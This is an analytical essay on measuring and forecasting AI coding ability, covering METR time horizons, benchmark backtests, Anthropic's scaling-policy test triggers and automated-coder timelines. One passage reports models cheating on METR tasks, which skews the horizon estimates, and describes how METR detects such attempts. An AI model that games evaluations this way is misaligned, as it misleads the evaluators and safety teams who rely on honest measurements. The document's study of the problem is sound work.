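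The choice matters more to someone who needs a reliable model. A safety team or buyer who calculated the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon by assuming a constant failure rate would probably greatly overestimate it. The error could be even larger at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

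### Too few long tasks

An evaluator can locate a model's horizon only if the suite includes tasks the model often fails. When METR released the current suite in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed completing just five of those, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the tasks lack a valid measured time.

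This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. It was clearly better than earlier models, but the data could not show by how much. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

With so few hard tasks, the scoring of individual attempts can also change the result greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, a larger ratio than the one between the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find possible cheating, and several people then review the suspicious attempts.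 Even if METR found every case, it would still have to decide how to score them, because an attempt in which a model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

### Whose time?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its measurements on a very small and biased sample of people. The effect depends on the kind of bias. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical programmers on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the ratios between models and the doubling times would be correct. If METR overestimated completion times only for the long tasks, where it mostly relies on estimates, the measured lead of recent models over older ones would be too large.

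METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the testers don't know the code or the project. It suggests interpreting a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already worked on the project might need much less time.

Averaging only successful completion times could instead underestimate how long a hard task would take most professionals, because the people who succeed may be unusually good at it.

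### From passing tests to useful work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score nearly all of them. Witkin argues that they are too unrealistic to show much about models' usefulness. Few require a model to work with anyone else, use a limited resource carefully or avoid mistakes with serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

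A program can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, states that maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. The summary gives no details of the study, but METR also reports that agents' success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

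OpenAI's internal figures come from messier work. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours in October 2026, although METR had put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It puts the horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible.

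These comparisons show that a horizon measured on METR's suite shouldn't be applied directly to ordinary work. They can't show how much of the gap comes from messier tasks, because the companies also used different models from the ones METR tested, and their researchers know the code well. Work that would take METR's testers a day might take an OpenAI researcher an hour or two.

A single horizon also combines very different skills. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Human time alone doesn't distinguish a two-hour concurrency problem from two hours of routine work, but Khlaaf and colleagues' attributes would help.

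METR's November update covers a wider range of tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Human experts had to assess the output to measure this kind of ability, a requirement that Khlaaf and colleagues had also accepted in 2022.

### Horizons and model size

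An evaluator can measure a model's horizon without knowing its size, architecture or training compute, so it's possible to compare GPT-5 with Opus 4.5, whose sizes are secret. For the same reason, the horizon alone can't show why the newer model is better. More parameters, better data, more reinforcement learning or a better scaffold could each lengthen it by the same amount.

If two models differ only in size, run in the same scaffold and share the slope β, the effect of size, in doublings of the horizon, is

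log₂(t₂ / t₁) = (α₂ − α₁) / β

where t₁ and t₂ are the 50% horizons and α₁ and α₂ are the constants from METR's formula. Comparing two architectures would work in the same way, provided they had the same training data and compute. METR has tested some models whose sizes are public, including gpt-oss-120b, but such models usually differ from one another in much more than size.

If Nguyen and Fithian's curve is right, longer tasks are hardly any harder in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. A small, steady improvement across a series of small models whose horizons pass through that range could therefore also produce a sudden tenfold jump in horizon, which would look like a new ability.

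## How well do these measures forecast later code models?

Safety teams and governments sometimes have to plan for a code model before it is built. Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's interest in this problem in *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models*. They didn't think Codex threatened large-scale economic disruption, but thought later models could. They wanted to study the effects of Codex early, partly to help researchers learn to forecast the effects of its successors.

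Manning and colleagues proposed studying effects on productivity, employment, skill development, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. They suggested giving Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms, and building benchmarks that match the tasks in a job to what models can do. The results were meant to inform decisions about whether and how to release a model, how to design future models, and what governments should do.

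Forecasting any of these effects requires predicting how capable the next model will be, and then how much that capability will change the work people finish. Pass rates, capability indices and time horizons can help only with the first prediction.

### When should a developer test again?

A safety team also needs to know when a new model differs enough from the last one to need full testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full tests for dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have them. Either of two conditions was enough:

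- On automated tests in risky fields, the model showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds had accumulated.

The first condition uses the compute-equivalent gain as a trigger. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, including code, but called the method an open research question. For improvements made after pretraining, it relied on elapsed time because it had no metric for their effect.

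The two conditions may have been about equally strict. By Ho and colleagues' average for the Llama families, a fourfold increase in compute adds about 5.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. Using the Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 estimate alone puts the figure between about three and a half and six months.

Anthropic originally required tests every three months. The tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a danger threshold even after a further sixfold increase in effective compute. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish this safety margin, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of it. The company relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capability rose fairly smoothly with scale,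 but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In October 2024 it dropped the margin and extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

A critic in the online discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition was met, and wanted a firm commitment to full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion acknowledged that earlier tests had significantly under-elicited the models, meaning that testers had not got the best performance out of them. The employee thought the models were still far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter, but a forecast based on such scores would start too low.

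Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. The section on timing gives no figure for effective compute, so the decision now depends more on judgment.

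Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses a numerical measure of progress in its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Effective compute would grow fourfold in about 7.6 months at the normal rate and about 3.8 months at the doubled rate.

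Anthropic writes in the same document that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it had also reported that an earlier threshold, for automating the work of a junior researcher, was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

### Six ways to forecast a score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published one of the few public forecasts of coding scores that has both a tested method and a date. They tried to predict the frontier, meaning the best score any model would have reached by a given date.

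They compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four use the same inputs to predict one of two general measures of capability, then predict the benchmark score from that measure. The first measure is PC-1, the main factor in Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's observational scaling laws. The second is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

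Elo ratings come from chess. In the usual version, a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Unlike PC-1, Elo has no maximum score, but a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool.

With a model's release date as x and its Elo rating as z, the method uses

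z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

where y is the benchmark score, σ is the S-curve from item response theory, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = ecx + ed + f

The log-odds of the best score therefore rise by the same amount every month, as they do in the direct method from release date. The methods differ in fitting, since the link between Elo and benchmark scores in the two-step method can be fitted to all models, not just the few at the frontier.

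Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
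|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

(The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods. It is probably a rough summary of everything that improves over time, including compute, data and algorithms. But it is a poor way to compare individual models, because it can't distinguish a large model from a small one released the same day. In a separate test on all the models, not just the frontier, predicting scores from release date gave an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1.

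The backtest is limited evidence for a forecast of coding ability. None of the six benchmarks tests code generation, and few models were at the frontier. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecast extended almost a year ahead.

### How good was the forecast?

Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. It came second in the backtest, but nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1 and most had no published training compute. They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified.

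The low forecast was for models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per task. It used results from 17 models run this way. The high forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% in the simple scaffold and 87% for the best agents.

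The high forecast of 87% for January 2026 was at least 6 points too high, since OpenAI reported that the best score in February was 80.9%. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the frontier to reach 90% around March 2026. Together, the two forecasts imply that log-odds would rise by about 0.15 a month, and at that rate the actual frontier was roughly three months behind the forecast.

That is still a fairly good result. The error was smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest, and a forecast that the score would stay at 62.2% would have missed by almost 19 points.

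The S-curve also assumed that a perfect agent could score 100%. OpenAI's audit suggests that about 16% of the tasks had serious faults, so progress might have slowed near 84% even if models kept improving. But Claude Opus 5.5 later solved 458 or 459 of the 492 tasks that Liu and Han used, so it would have scored about 92% on the full set even if it had failed all eight tasks they left out. The best models had therefore passed 90% by autumn 2026 at the latest. That date is probably later than the central forecast but well within its 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

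The low forecast of 54% is harder to grade, because a fair test would require running January's models in the original scaffold. The closest evidence is from later in 2026, when the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 71.5% of the 445 easier tasks in mini-SWE-agent. That would be about 64% of the full benchmark even if it had failed all the other tasks, so the forecast was probably too low, at least for the strongest models.

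Pimpale and colleagues warned that both forecasts might be too low, because models were beginning to use much more computation when answering. They seem to have been right only about the simple scaffold. Developers now train models to work as agents, so a good model presumably depends less on a specialised scaffold. If so, the 33-point gap that Pimpale and colleagues predicted between simple and specialised agents has mostly disappeared.

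### Forecasts by experts and scenarios

Experts' forecasts can also be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast results on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The panel forecast 14%, but the best result was 33%.

That result came from solving only five of 15 problems, on an earlier version of the problem set. A model with a true pass rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. Testing many models and reporting the best would make a lucky result more likely. The panel probably underestimated progress, but the size of its error is very uncertain.

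*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research. Its developers, the AI Futures Project, have since compared it with actual events. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They included specific details even when those details were unlikely, so a wrong detail counts less against the scenario than a wrong overall pace.

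In its latest assessment, AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The team thinks the early-2026 chapter, on automating coding, was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

The scenario's developers are grading their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. This time they removed older predictions, including some about benchmarks in mid-2025. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower. The range of 70% to 90% is therefore a rough judgment, though it suggests that progress has been slower than in the scenario.

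Lifland's own forecast also seems to have done better than the model behind the scenario. That model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, while his median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, but neither date has arrived, so the forecasts can't be checked yet.

### What forecasts of an automated coder rest on

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the date in three ways, using time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

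Time horizon is hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will speed up.

Coding uplift is how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI as without it. The team's simple model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. The time until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder is then

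t = T log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would bring, and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for T, which give 21 months. Changing one of these estimates at a time gives:

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
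| Automated coder brings 32-fold uplift | 5.0 | 25 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |

The two lowest values for today's uplift come from a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. When the starting uplift is small, even a modest difference in its value can move the forecast by a year.

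The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the part that AI adds doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure is the median among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from comparing different statistics. The AI Futures Project raised the estimated doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

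The team found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that trend to the revenue it thinks would correspond to an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company's revenue could therefore grow tenfold without its model becoming much better at coding.

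All three methods gave similar dates, which the team finds somewhat encouraging. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift estimates.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team reports that its forecasts have since moved slightly earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government restriction or a voluntary pause would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

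Lifland's median is later than Kokotajlo's partly because of possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of good training data. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* focuses on a key assumption of *AI 2027*, that strong coding agents will develop into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. An agent could write code very quickly and still choose poor experiments. That would weaken a forecast of automated research more than one of automated coding.

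80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds much of the recent evidence for short timelines less decisive than it first appears. It lists the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. Time horizon is especially vulnerable to this problem because most of METR's tasks are clean.

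### From 16 hours to a working year

A simple calculation shows how much a horizon forecast depends on the growth rate. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which takes

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings

The calculation below assumes that each doubling takes the same time. It is arithmetic and not a forecast.

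| Start and target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to one working year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 16 hours to three working years | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 hours to one working year | 10.4 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 5.6 years |

The last row corrects for a mismatch in success rates. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is an 80% time horizon of one year, while the 16-hour figure is a 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite, the 80% horizon was only about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. If the same ratio held for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be about 1.5 hours, which adds 3.4 doublings. Its true ratio could be quite different, and 16 hours is only a lower bound.

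On these figures, the 80% horizon would have to double about every two and a half months from April 2026 to reach one year by mid-2028. Kokotajlo estimates that it currently doubles every four months. Meeting that date would therefore require faster doubling, a starting horizon longer than 1.5 hours, or a lower threshold.

Kokotajlo has already lowered the threshold once, from three years to one in the first quarter of 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated rate, so part of the change in his median came from revising what he thinks an automated coder needs rather than from faster growth in horizons.

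### Does more capability mean more finished work?

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not solve the second step of Manning and colleagues' problem. In September 2026, Naam interpreted models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, although the best benchmark scores were still rising.

OpenAI's own estimates are more favourable because its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks has doubled since March. The two accounts may rely on different tasks, and neither compares similar teams with and without the newer models.

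Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied what happens after code is written, when it becomes a product. MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. A forecast that assumed releases would grow as fast as coding activity would have been far too high.

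One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes and fix whatever breaks. If coding takes up a share f of the work and AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. This formula is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose the 180% rise in activity meant that coding had become 2.8 times as fast, and the 30% rise in releases meant that the whole process had become 1.3 times as fast. Coding would then make up about 36% of the work. With the same share, even a 20-fold speedup in coding would make the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

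These figures are only an illustration, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. The share of work that AI speeds up can also grow as agents learn to review and test software. A forecaster would have to predict both that share and the model's coding ability, but a coding benchmark measures only coding ability. The randomised trials that Manning and colleagues proposed in 2022 could measure the effect on finished work directly, though only for models that already exist.
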